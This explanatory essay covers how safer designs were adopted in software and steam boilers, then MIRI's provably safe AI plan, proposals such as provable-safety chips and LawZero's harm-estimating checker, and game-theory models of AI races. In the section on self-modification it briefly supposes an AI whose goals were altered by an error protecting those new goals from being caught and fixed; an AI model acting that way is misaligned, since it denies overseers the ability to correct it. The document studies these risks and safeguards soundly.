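However, memory errors remained the most common cause of Microsoft's security problems. In 2019 the company estimated that they made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it catalogued, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft promuove Rust a linguaggio di prima classe*.

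### Memory-safe languages

A memory error happens when a program reads or writes memory that it should not be using. A buffer overflow is one kind. Another common kind, called use-after-free, works like this:

1. A program asks for a block of memory to hold a customer's record, and notes the address.
2. It finishes with the record and gives the block back, but one part of the program still has the old address.
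3. The system lends the same block to another part of the program, which fills it with data sent by a stranger.
4. The first part goes to the old address and treats the stranger's data as the customer's record. If the record included the location of the next instructions to run, the stranger can now choose them.

C and C++ leave it to the programmer to avoid memory errors, because constant checking would make programs slower. Java and similar languages prevent one such error, using memory after it has been freed, with a garbage collector that frees memory only when nothing refers to it. The collector's extra work makes these languages awkward for the lowest levels of an operating system.

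Rust, a language whose first stable version came out in 2015, does most of the checking before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner. Other parts of the program may borrow the data under strict rules, and the compiler rejects any program in which a borrowed address might outlive the data. As a result, the compiler sometimes rejects programs that would have been safe, as Sarnacki (2026) notes in *Memory Safety Absolutists*. Programmers can mark part of the code "unsafe" when it needs to do something the compiler cannot check.

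Google has supported Rust for new parts of Android since 2021. Memory vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over about six years (The Tech Tribune, *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*) and was below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. Programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so the total number of flaws falls once new code stops adding new ones.

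The difference in vulnerability density is more striking. Google has found one memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. It caught the Rust vulnerability before release. One case is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the usual 95% range for a count of one only goes up to about 5.6. That would be 1.1 vulnerabilities per million lines, and the C and C++ rate would still be about 900 times higher. The age of the code is a more serious problem, because people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code, and the Rust code probably contains flaws nobody has found yet.

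Google was more surprised by the effect on speed. Its developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. They spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes, which also needed about 20% fewer revisions. Vander Stoep compares changes of similar size, and many of the developers worked in both languages. But Google did not assign work to the two languages at random, so Rust changes may more often belong to newer, tidier components. The figures also leave out the time developers spent learning Rust and writing the first draft. Even so, his conclusion that "the safer path is now also the faster one" is plausible for new code, since the Rust compiler catches mistakes that developers would otherwise have to track down later.

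Old code still contains serious security flaws. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical buffer overflow that might let attackers take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. The flaw was in a C++ file that dates from 2017. Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* (2026) reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive security fixes, though it is unclear whether this flaw affects them. Google has also put a Rust component into the modem of its Pixel 10 phone. One of its engineers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google makes it harder to exploit Pixel 10 modem firmware*, warns that most of the modem's code is still memory-unsafe and may contain other critical flaws. Microsoft announced in September 2026 that Rust was now fully supported for Windows development, but C++ will remain alongside it for many years, according to ITmedia's *RustとC++の共存をどう実現？*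 (2026).

Rust does not guarantee memory safety either. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, describes how Microsoft researchers used AI agents to find memory errors in Rust's standard libraries. Ordinary "safe" code could trigger some of these errors. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, argues that the raw counts of reported flaws that critics sometimes cite against Rust are misleading, because programmers in the two traditions treat potential flaws differently. Rust programmers generally call a library faulty if safe code could use it to corrupt memory, while C programmers would often blame whoever misused the library.

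The Fil-C compiler now adds memory safety to older languages as well, namely C and C++. It tracks which memory each pointer may access and stops the program if it tries to access anything else. This is similar to the access descriptors of the iAPX 432. The checks slow programs down, but owners of old software may prefer that to rewriting it.

### Steam boilers

On American rivers, the cheaper and more dangerous steam engine won and remained dominant until the law made it safer. James Watt had kept to low-pressure steam because he thought high pressure too dangerous. But high-pressure engines were lighter, cheaper and more powerful for their size, and they became the normal choice on the Mississippi and its tributaries. When a high-pressure boiler ruptures, the water inside is far above its normal boiling point, so much of it turns to steam at once and the boiler explodes. Between 1816 and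 1848, some 230 steamboat explosions killed about 2,500 people.

Congress first required regular inspections in 1838, but it gave the inspectors no standard to apply and left the boat owners to pay them. An Act of 1852 added pressure tests and licences for engineers, though only on passenger boats. Explosions became less common, but in April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a hastily patched boiler and several times its legal number of passengers, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people. Congress passed a third Act in 1871. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on lessons for AI regulation, classes all three Acts as efforts that failed to prevent harm, which seems harsh on the 1852 Act.

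Boilers on land went without similar rules for much longer. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company sold insurance with inspections, which gave it a direct interest in preventing explosions, but nobody had to buy its policies. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed a boiler law in 1907. Other states and cities wrote different rules, and manufacturers found it expensive to satisfy them all. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code in 1915, and many states then made it law.

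The code reduced much of boiler safety to arithmetic that a manufacturer could follow and an inspector could check. For a cylindrical shell, the rule was

maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness × efficiency of the joint) ÷ (radius × safety factor).

Suppose the steel can bear 55,000 pounds per square inch, the plate is half an inch thick, the riveted joint keeps 80% of the plate's strength, and the radius is 30 inches. The shell should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch. Under the code's safety factor of 5, its owner could run it at up to about 147 pounds per square inch.

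A boiler five times as strong as it needs to be costs more because it takes more steel. But where the code was law, every manufacturer had to pay for that steel, so none could undercut the others with thinner plates. Explosions became rare over the following decades, even though engineers kept raising the pressure. Welding, better steel and automatic controls also helped.

The law review note argues that rules for new technologies succeed only if they include technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. The boiler code had the expertise and was easy to revise, but a private society wrote it and the states adopted it one at a time, so central oversight may be less essential than the note suggests.

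Its point about adapting is stronger. California's S.B. 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The note cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Models that the bill would have covered in 2024 could soon have become too cheap to qualify. The boiler formula does not go out of date in this way, because the permitted pressure changes with the size and strength of the boiler.

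### What the successes had in common

In these cases, someone who could change the design had a reason to do so. Microsoft risked losing its web server customers, Google has to deal with emergency patches and withdrawn changes, and boiler makers could not legally sell a weak boiler in states that had adopted the code. The people who suffered most from the unsafe designs had little direct influence. Steamboat passengers, for example, died for decades before Congress passed a law that had much effect.

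As with TLS and V.90, people could adopt the safer design without starting over. Windows users installed an update, Android's programmers wrote new components in Rust alongside the old C++, and boiler makers kept making high-pressure boilers but with stronger shells.

The extra cost of safety also did not put the safer product at a lasting disadvantage. Rust seems to save its users time, and the boiler code imposed the same cost on all competitors. Microsoft did spend more on safety than its rivals, but it was already dominant enough to afford it.

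All three repairs took a long time and followed serious accidents. The first famous internet worm, in 1988, spread partly through a buffer overflow, and Google did not begin supporting Rust in Android until 33 years later. The repairs were possible because people could recover from each accident and learn from it.

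## Would a provably safe AI take longer to build?

In the early 2010s the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit, wanted to build an advanced AI that would be safe from the start, because it feared that nobody would get a second attempt. It planned to develop a mathematical theory of how an AI could acquire and keep goals that are good for people, then build such an AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of system Friendly AI. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

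Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala expected the institute to lose this race. They accepted that it led the world in the theory, since almost nobody else was working on it, but saw no reason why it should be first to build anything. They thought a team that could use any technique that seemed to work would have a "decisive lead" over one that started from pure theory. They gave OpenCog as an example of a less constrained project, since it combined many methods that might interact in ways its designers had not foreseen.

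### Is partial safety a better bet?

Fox and Sotala also wanted someone to work on imperfect safeguards for imperfect systems. Suppose the institute has a 10% chance of achieving a fully safe design and a 40% chance of implementing a cruder approach, which would have a 40% chance of producing a safe system. The cruder approach then has a 16% chance overall of leading to a safe system, compared with 10% for the fully safe design.

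- Full safety: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- Partial safety: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

With these illustrative figures, the cruder approach has a 16% chance of a good outcome, compared with 10% for the provable design. If the other numbers stay the same, the cruder approach has the higher chance as long as its safeguards are more than 25% likely to work.

Fox and Sotala made one exception. If the first human-level AI were certain to improve itself beyond anyone's control almost immediately, a provably safe design might be the only one worth attempting, even if it was unlikely to succeed. They did not think anyone knew whether this would happen.

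They also doubted that a proof would be enough. The proof might contain a mistake, and any working program would need shortcuts that the theory did not cover. In the discussion below their essay, a cryptography research assistant recalled a theorem from a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. The institute would therefore need ordinary safeguards as well as its proof, and the safe design would take even longer to build.

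Yudkowsky replied that they had misrepresented him, since he did not expect perfect safety either. He objected mainly to the 40%. He had heard many ideas that their inventors gave perhaps a 40% chance of working, and he was sure that none of them would work. He thought designers who are satisfied with 40% never examine a problem closely enough to discover that their real chance is close to zero. If he was right, the second line of the calculation should be 0.40 × 0 = 0.

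### How small errors could add up

Yudkowsky's reason was that an advanced AI might rewrite its own code a very large number of times, and any one change might damage its goals. If each change has an independent probability *p* of doing so, the chance that the goals survive *n* changes is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a fatal error in each change | After 1,000 changes | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
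|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | Effectively zero |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion | Nearly 100% | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The AI would need an error rate of about one in ten billion per change to have a 90% chance of surviving a billion changes to its code. Yudkowsky hoped to achieve this with proofs, because computer chips are predictable enough for an AI to reason exactly about what each change will do.

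Yudkowsky explained the worry further that October, in a discussion recorded in *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He said an error in the part of an AI that controls how it modifies itself could "twist the future purpose of the system". Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, asked why statistical testing could not give enough assurance. Yudkowsky replied that he would trust a thousand successful trials to predict the next one if the conditions were the same, but that a superintelligent AI would operate in conditions no earlier test had covered.

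Two other participants in the 2013 debate objected to the multiplication. Tim Tyler argued that people, or the AI, could find and fix errors along the way. But if each change has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a fatal error, and someone catches 99% of those errors in time, the chance of surviving a billion changes is still only about 0.005%. Catching 99.99% would raise it to about 90%. An AI with sound goals would have a reason to help catch errors, because it would want to keep those goals, but if an error changed its goals, it would have the same reason to protect the new ones.

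Loup Vaillant's stronger objection was that the errors are not independent. Suppose the method for checking changes has a 50% chance of being sound, so that no change ever damages the AI's goals, and a 50% chance of being flawed, so that failure is practically certain. The AI then has a 50% chance of surviving a billion changes, not zero. The error rate might also fall as the AI improves. If it starts at 1% and halves with every change, the chance of surviving any number of changes is about 98%.

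The formula shows only that near-certain failure is possible, because nobody has measured *p*, and *n* may be much smaller than a billion as long as people still decide when to release a new version. If each release had a 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of making 50 releases without one would be about 60%. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an AI that rewrites itself rapidly without supervision.

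### Could the safe design be quicker?

Fox had heard people at the institute argue that its design would be faster to build. They believed that nobody could add safety to a finished AI, so safety research would have to settle basic questions about how to design an intelligent system, while rivals would waste years on misguided designs. One participant in the discussion likewise expected people who understood the problem to get results sooner than people who tried whatever seemed promising.

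A good theory can save a great deal of trial and error, but Fox and Sotala reasonably answered that even a perfect theory of intelligence would leave most of the engineering undone. They pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, from which its developers had built only toy programs. They also argued that the stronger rival teams would try to understand what they were doing too, and would fill any gaps with methods that seemed to work.

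A theory that speeds up AI in general also helps careless builders. Another participant suggested that the institute might first have to learn how to build an AI that pursues any given goal, and then spend much longer working out which goal to give it. A rival could copy the method and skip the work of choosing a goal. This is a reason to keep the research secret, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a proof or help with it.

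The institute did not defend the claim very firmly. In one reply to Fox, it said its design probably would not have a lead. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared a safe design to autopilot software, whose builders choose a different structure because they need guarantees about how it will behave.

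But not every part would need such guarantees. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a safe AI could include a vision system that Google had trained by statistical methods. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, provided the component only formed beliefs about the world and did not choose actions. He was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a complete AI. Steinhardt argued that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development developers can add it. Building it in from the beginning needs the least technical work, but someone must persuade the builders to do it.

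### What happened to the plan

Deep learning produced today's leading AI systems. Engineers choose the general structure of a neural network, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers inside it to reduce its errors on examples. Engineers don't write most of the rules that the finished system follows, so they have no detailed design to compare with a specification. Muehlhauser's guess was nearly right, though the leading systems depended less on joining many narrow programs than he or Fox had expected.

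In 2017 MIRI began new research, much of it confidential, partly to find a foundation for AI that would not depend on gradient descent. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, as saying that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the theory, his team's execution or the difficulty of the subject. But he said the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought human-level AI might arrive.

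In 2023 MIRI changed direction and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Malo Bourgon, its next chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that it did so because it thought researchers were very unlikely to make AI safe quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI kept some research going but gave policy and public communication a higher priority. By December 2025 its governance work included planning how a halt could operate and studying whether anyone could monitor the computing power that advanced AI needs (MIRI 2025). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports six new papers from its governance researchers.

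#### Was the prediction right?

Fox and Sotala were right about who would build powerful AI first. The companies that built it had no proof that it was safe, and MIRI, the institute that wanted such a proof, gave up. MIRI explained that its work was too slow for the time available, which also fits Fox and Sotala's argument.

But MIRI never had a provable design that was close to ready, so nobody can say how much later it would have arrived. Digital's engineers, however, had a working VAX kernel and could trace part of its delay to security. MIRI may have been attempting something that is impossible, or that nobody yet knew how to start. A commenter on *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* warned MIRI in 2013 that its rivals were working on "an easier problem". The warning was sound, but that difference in difficulty makes the case poor evidence about a race between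 two teams that could both finish.

The two sides also had very unequal funding. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, while Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. With so much less money, MIRI would probably have lost even if safety had required no extra work. But investors may have preferred OpenAI's approach because it produced useful results without waiting for a theory, in which case the difference in method partly caused the difference in funding.

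It is unclear how seriously MIRI was racing. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", but added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) treats building a world-changing AI as the institute's central plan at the time. But a commenter who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade thought they mostly wanted to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgement of people who would later make important decisions.

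Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, thinks it was a bad one even if the mathematics had turned out to be easy, because a small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden problem. Only a reckless team would therefore have switched its AI on. If he is right, careful builders face a further delay that careless ones avoid, because after finishing the system they still have to convince themselves and others that it is ready.

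Dai also says that the plan predictably encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Steven Byrnes, arguing partly as devil's advocate, doubts this. He thinks DeepMind's founders probably expected MIRI to fail, since they chose a very different technical approach. He suspects that if MIRI did speed up its rivals, it was by telling people how powerful AI could become, which it could have done without trying to build it. He adds that any other group building such an AI would face most of the problems Dai lists, so the useful question is whether a better plan was available.

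### Current proposals for provable safety

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer ask for a proof that an AI is safe, and may never have asked for one in the sense their critics meant. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No" and adds that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. Its example is rowhammer, an attack in which a program that provably cannot write to a particular memory cell still changes the cell's contents, by switching the cells on either side so rapidly that they disturb it electrically. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes ideal transistors, which real computers don't have.

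The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro also took up the idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than people, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

1. People write a safety rule in precise mathematical form.
2. A powerful AI, which nobody needs to trust, writes a program together with a proof that the program obeys the rule.
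3. A much simpler program checks the proof. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people can rely on the result without understanding how the AI reached it.
4. Computer chips refuse to run any program that lacks a valid proof.

The last step needs worldwide industry standards. Like the boiler code, they would stop any company from gaining an advantage by skipping the safety work. Without them, a careless competitor can avoid the expense of proving its AI safe.

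Critics mostly object to the first step. A proof applies to a mathematical description, and the most serious dangers from AI involve people, diseases and societies that nobody can describe precisely enough. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to make only sequences that are provably safe. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell, a notable achievement. But a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might harm it in ways that take years to appear.

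A software proof may cover only a small part of a space mission's risk. Engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The method could rule out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor or an unexpected gust of wind. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating all software failures would then reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

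The critics' argument is convincing against a general promise that AI will do no harm, but weaker against narrower rules. Engineers could prove, without simulating a human body, that a DNA synthesizer makes only the sequences on an approved list. But researchers often need new sequences, so the list would block a lot of useful work, which is a bigger drawback here than any delay in building the machine.

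#### Guaranteed safe AI and LawZero

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The model can include uncertainty, so the guarantee may only be that the risk stays below a stated limit. If the model is inaccurate, the guarantee may not hold. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple that follows this approach.

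Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, started a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. It would try to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could use it to check an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high. This check would not prove that an action was safe, and it would fail if the estimates were badly wrong.

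Both proposals avoid the contest that MIRI faced, because they would add a checker to powerful AI built by other means. The safe system would not have to replace its rivals, much as Rust did not have to replace all of Android's old code. But every check would need extra computing, and companies would have to be willing to let the checker block profitable actions. The training they already use to make models behave well provides no proof, but it requires less of them.

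### Will AI make proofs cheap?

Until recently, even programs with a clear specification took a great deal of work to verify. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that seL4, a small operating system kernel, matched its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, was itself about 200,000 lines long, and took roughly 20 person-years. Each person therefore verified about two lines of code per working day, no better than the rate experts gave for verification in the days of the Orange Book.

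AI can now do much of this work. For *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer would accept. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find many proof steps automatically, 44% in a version of Rust built for verification, and 27% in Lean, where the programmer usually has to supply more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks, which involved only filling in the missing parts of proofs, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

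Most of these programs were short, and a large system is harder because its parts depend on one another. The results date from September 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development. He pointed out that proofs suit language models unusually well because a checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again.

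People still have to decide what to prove. A program that sorts a list has an obvious specification: the output must contain the same items as the input, in the right order. If the specification doesn't require the same items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Reviewers can catch that mistake easily, but a gap in the specification for a hospital's records system would be much harder to spot. No one has written a specification for an AI that is supposed to be harmless in every situation.

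Cheap proofs would therefore help first with the software around an AI, such as the operating system it runs on and the barriers meant to contain it. A company could afford protections that Digital abandoned in 1990, and finish them before its hardware went out of date. If proofs become cheap enough, a careless rival will save little by leaving them out of that software, but it could still save a lot of time by not working out what the AI itself should be forbidden to do.

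## What do models and experiments on AI races show?

MIRI and its much richer rivals were too unevenly matched to show what happens when two capable teams race. Researchers have studied such races with game theory, which works out each player's best choice given what the others are likely to do. Almost all of their models assume that a more careful team moves more slowly or builds a weaker product. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time that developers give up to make an AI system behave as intended.

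### Teams that trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

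A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures the team's hostility toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two fully hostile teams compete, skill runs from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's.

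1. If both choose the same level of safety, each has a 50% chance of winning.
2. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point.
3. That extra chance is worth 0.01 × *s*, because winning is only useful if the AI works.
4. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. This costs 0.005.
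5. The gain is larger than the cost whenever *s* is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5.

The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and each team has a 25% chance of building an AI that works. If both had kept to full safety, each would have had a 50% chance. But a team that returned to full safety while its rival stayed at 0.5 would win only one race in eight.

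With *n* teams that know nobody's skill, the risk of disaster is

1 − µ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With µ = 1 they give these risks:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
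| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams cut corners in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

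Ignorance is safest because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. But at *e* = 0.5, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own skill, so Armstrong and colleagues' summary that danger grows with information is too simple. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that openness about capabilities usually lowers the risk compared with private knowledge. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

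### When unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models players who copy whoever is doing well, rather than calculating their best move, so a successful strategy spreads through the population.

Two players compete in a race that takes a safe player *W* rounds. They share a benefit, *b*, in every round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize, *B*. A safe player gives up an amount, *c*, each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but with probability *p* suffers a disaster and loses everything. In each round, others may also discover the unsafe work, in which case the unsafe player earns nothing for that round.

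In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way, and two conditions decide the result.

- Two unsafe players share the prize *v* times sooner than two safe ones, so they earn *v* times as much per round if they avoid disaster. They are better off than two safe players when *v*(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means that *p* is below 1 − 1/*v*.
- An unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe opponent and half of it from an unsafe one. A safe player gets half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of opponent are equally common, unsafe play does better when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*v*), and so it tends to spread.

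If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. Below 33%, everybody is unsafe and the group is better off for it. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play spreads although all the players would do better if everyone were safe. Above 78%, safe play takes over. With five teams, this upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

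Long races can produce the opposite problem, too much caution. When the prize is so distant that regular income matters more, players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move can do well. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no chance that unsafe play is discovered, this strategy has the advantage over constant unsafe play once the risk passes 25%, although unsafe play is better for the group up to 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that governments may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking, and that regulation could do harm if governments misjudge the length of the race.

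That advice depends heavily on whose payoffs are counted, and the model includes only those of the competing teams. In one extension, a disaster also harms the other teams, but nobody outside the race. By that measure, a technology with a 30% chance of disaster can look worthwhile, though few of the outsiders it endangers would agree.

### The most reckless player sets the level

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each build their own version of a technology and decide how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a player's product stronger, but beyond some limit that nobody knows, the technology causes a catastrophe for all players. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, π for winning and 0 for losing.

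If one player has looser restrictions than the rest, the risk of catastrophe depends on that player alone. The others can loosen their restrictions to the same level without adding any danger, and doing so improves their chances of winning, so all the players end up with equally loose restrictions. The player who values the prize most sets that level, however much the others care about safety, because that player gains the most from loosening further.

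The danger depends on how much a small advantage raises the chance of winning, which Polborn measures with a number, α. A product 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time if α is 3, and 95% of the time if α is 30. The table gives the chance of catastrophe, assuming that the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and that risk rises in proportion to looseness.

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
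|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Two players who both fear catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win may accept a 42% chance of it, and that is the most cautious stable outcome. It is also stable for every player to abandon all restraint, because a player gains nothing by keeping some when nobody else does.

A lone developer has no reason to risk a catastrophe. A second developer introduces that risk, but each additional one reduces it. A developer with nine rivals is less likely to win by slightly loosening its restrictions than a developer with one rival, while a catastrophe would harm it just as much. Polborn proves this only for cases where the developer that most values winning values it no more than avoiding a catastrophe.

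Other models contradict the result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a very broad range of abilities. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. In a large enough market, firms race even though they can expect to be worse off if AGI is reached. Polborn worked on both papers, so the disagreement comes from their assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. It would be unwise to base competition policy on either paper.

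### Dangerous technology and desperate laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how risk changes with the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance. Two states compete for a military or political advantage, and their knowledge grows as they go. At each stage a state can wait, deploy a limited version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version makes the state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

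Making the powerful version of a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose the powerful version has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the limited version has a 5% chance, and a state uses the limited version because it decides that 20% is too much. If researchers reduce the 20% to 12% and the state then thinks the powerful version is worth using, the risk it takes rises from 5% to 12%. Further research eventually brings the risk below 5%. The trade-off between power and safety is therefore most dangerous when it is moderately severe, because states avoid an extremely dangerous technology and a nearly safe one does little damage.

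The model also has the unexpected result that a race can become safer when the state that is behind catches up. A state that is behind will usually wait if it is only moderately hostile or too weak to have much chance. But a very hostile state that is not far behind may gamble on technology it does not understand. Catching up reduces the danger because the state can then compete with a version it understands better. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, a close race is the most dangerous kind when teams know each other's skill, because catching up increases the pressure without adding any knowledge about safety.

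### Would a developer stop if its rivals did?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why self-interest may not stop competitors from deploying a dangerous AI, even if a disaster would harm them all equally. A player who expects a rival to deploy one anyway faces the same risk whether or not they deploy too, so their choice depends only on who gets the prize. Players then race as if there were no danger, however large it is. This is bleaker than Polborn's model, in which a player who goes further than the others adds to the danger and has to take that into account.

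Whether firms can see each other stop matters a great deal. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they cannot observe each other properly, each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. When the hazard is low, both race all the time. Joint pauses would be easier to sustain if the firms took into account the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

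*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, researching safety and making AI more capable. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule made all three devote the same, smaller share of computing power to capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

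Gan took the first two of those figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed, so these figures are not predictions. Delay helps mainly because safety researchers keep learning during the extra months. If they learned nothing, going slower could mean living with a dangerous system for longer.

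The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the normal share, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. The White House Accord of September 2026, under which six companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed, does not slow the race in this model. Companies would slow down voluntarily if all of them published every advance immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

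### An experiment with 338 people

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported a test of how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Han also co-wrote *To regulate or not*. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the task. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

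Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, each player chose "safe", which moved them one step forward, or "unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps. After each round they saw what the other had chosen. A race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

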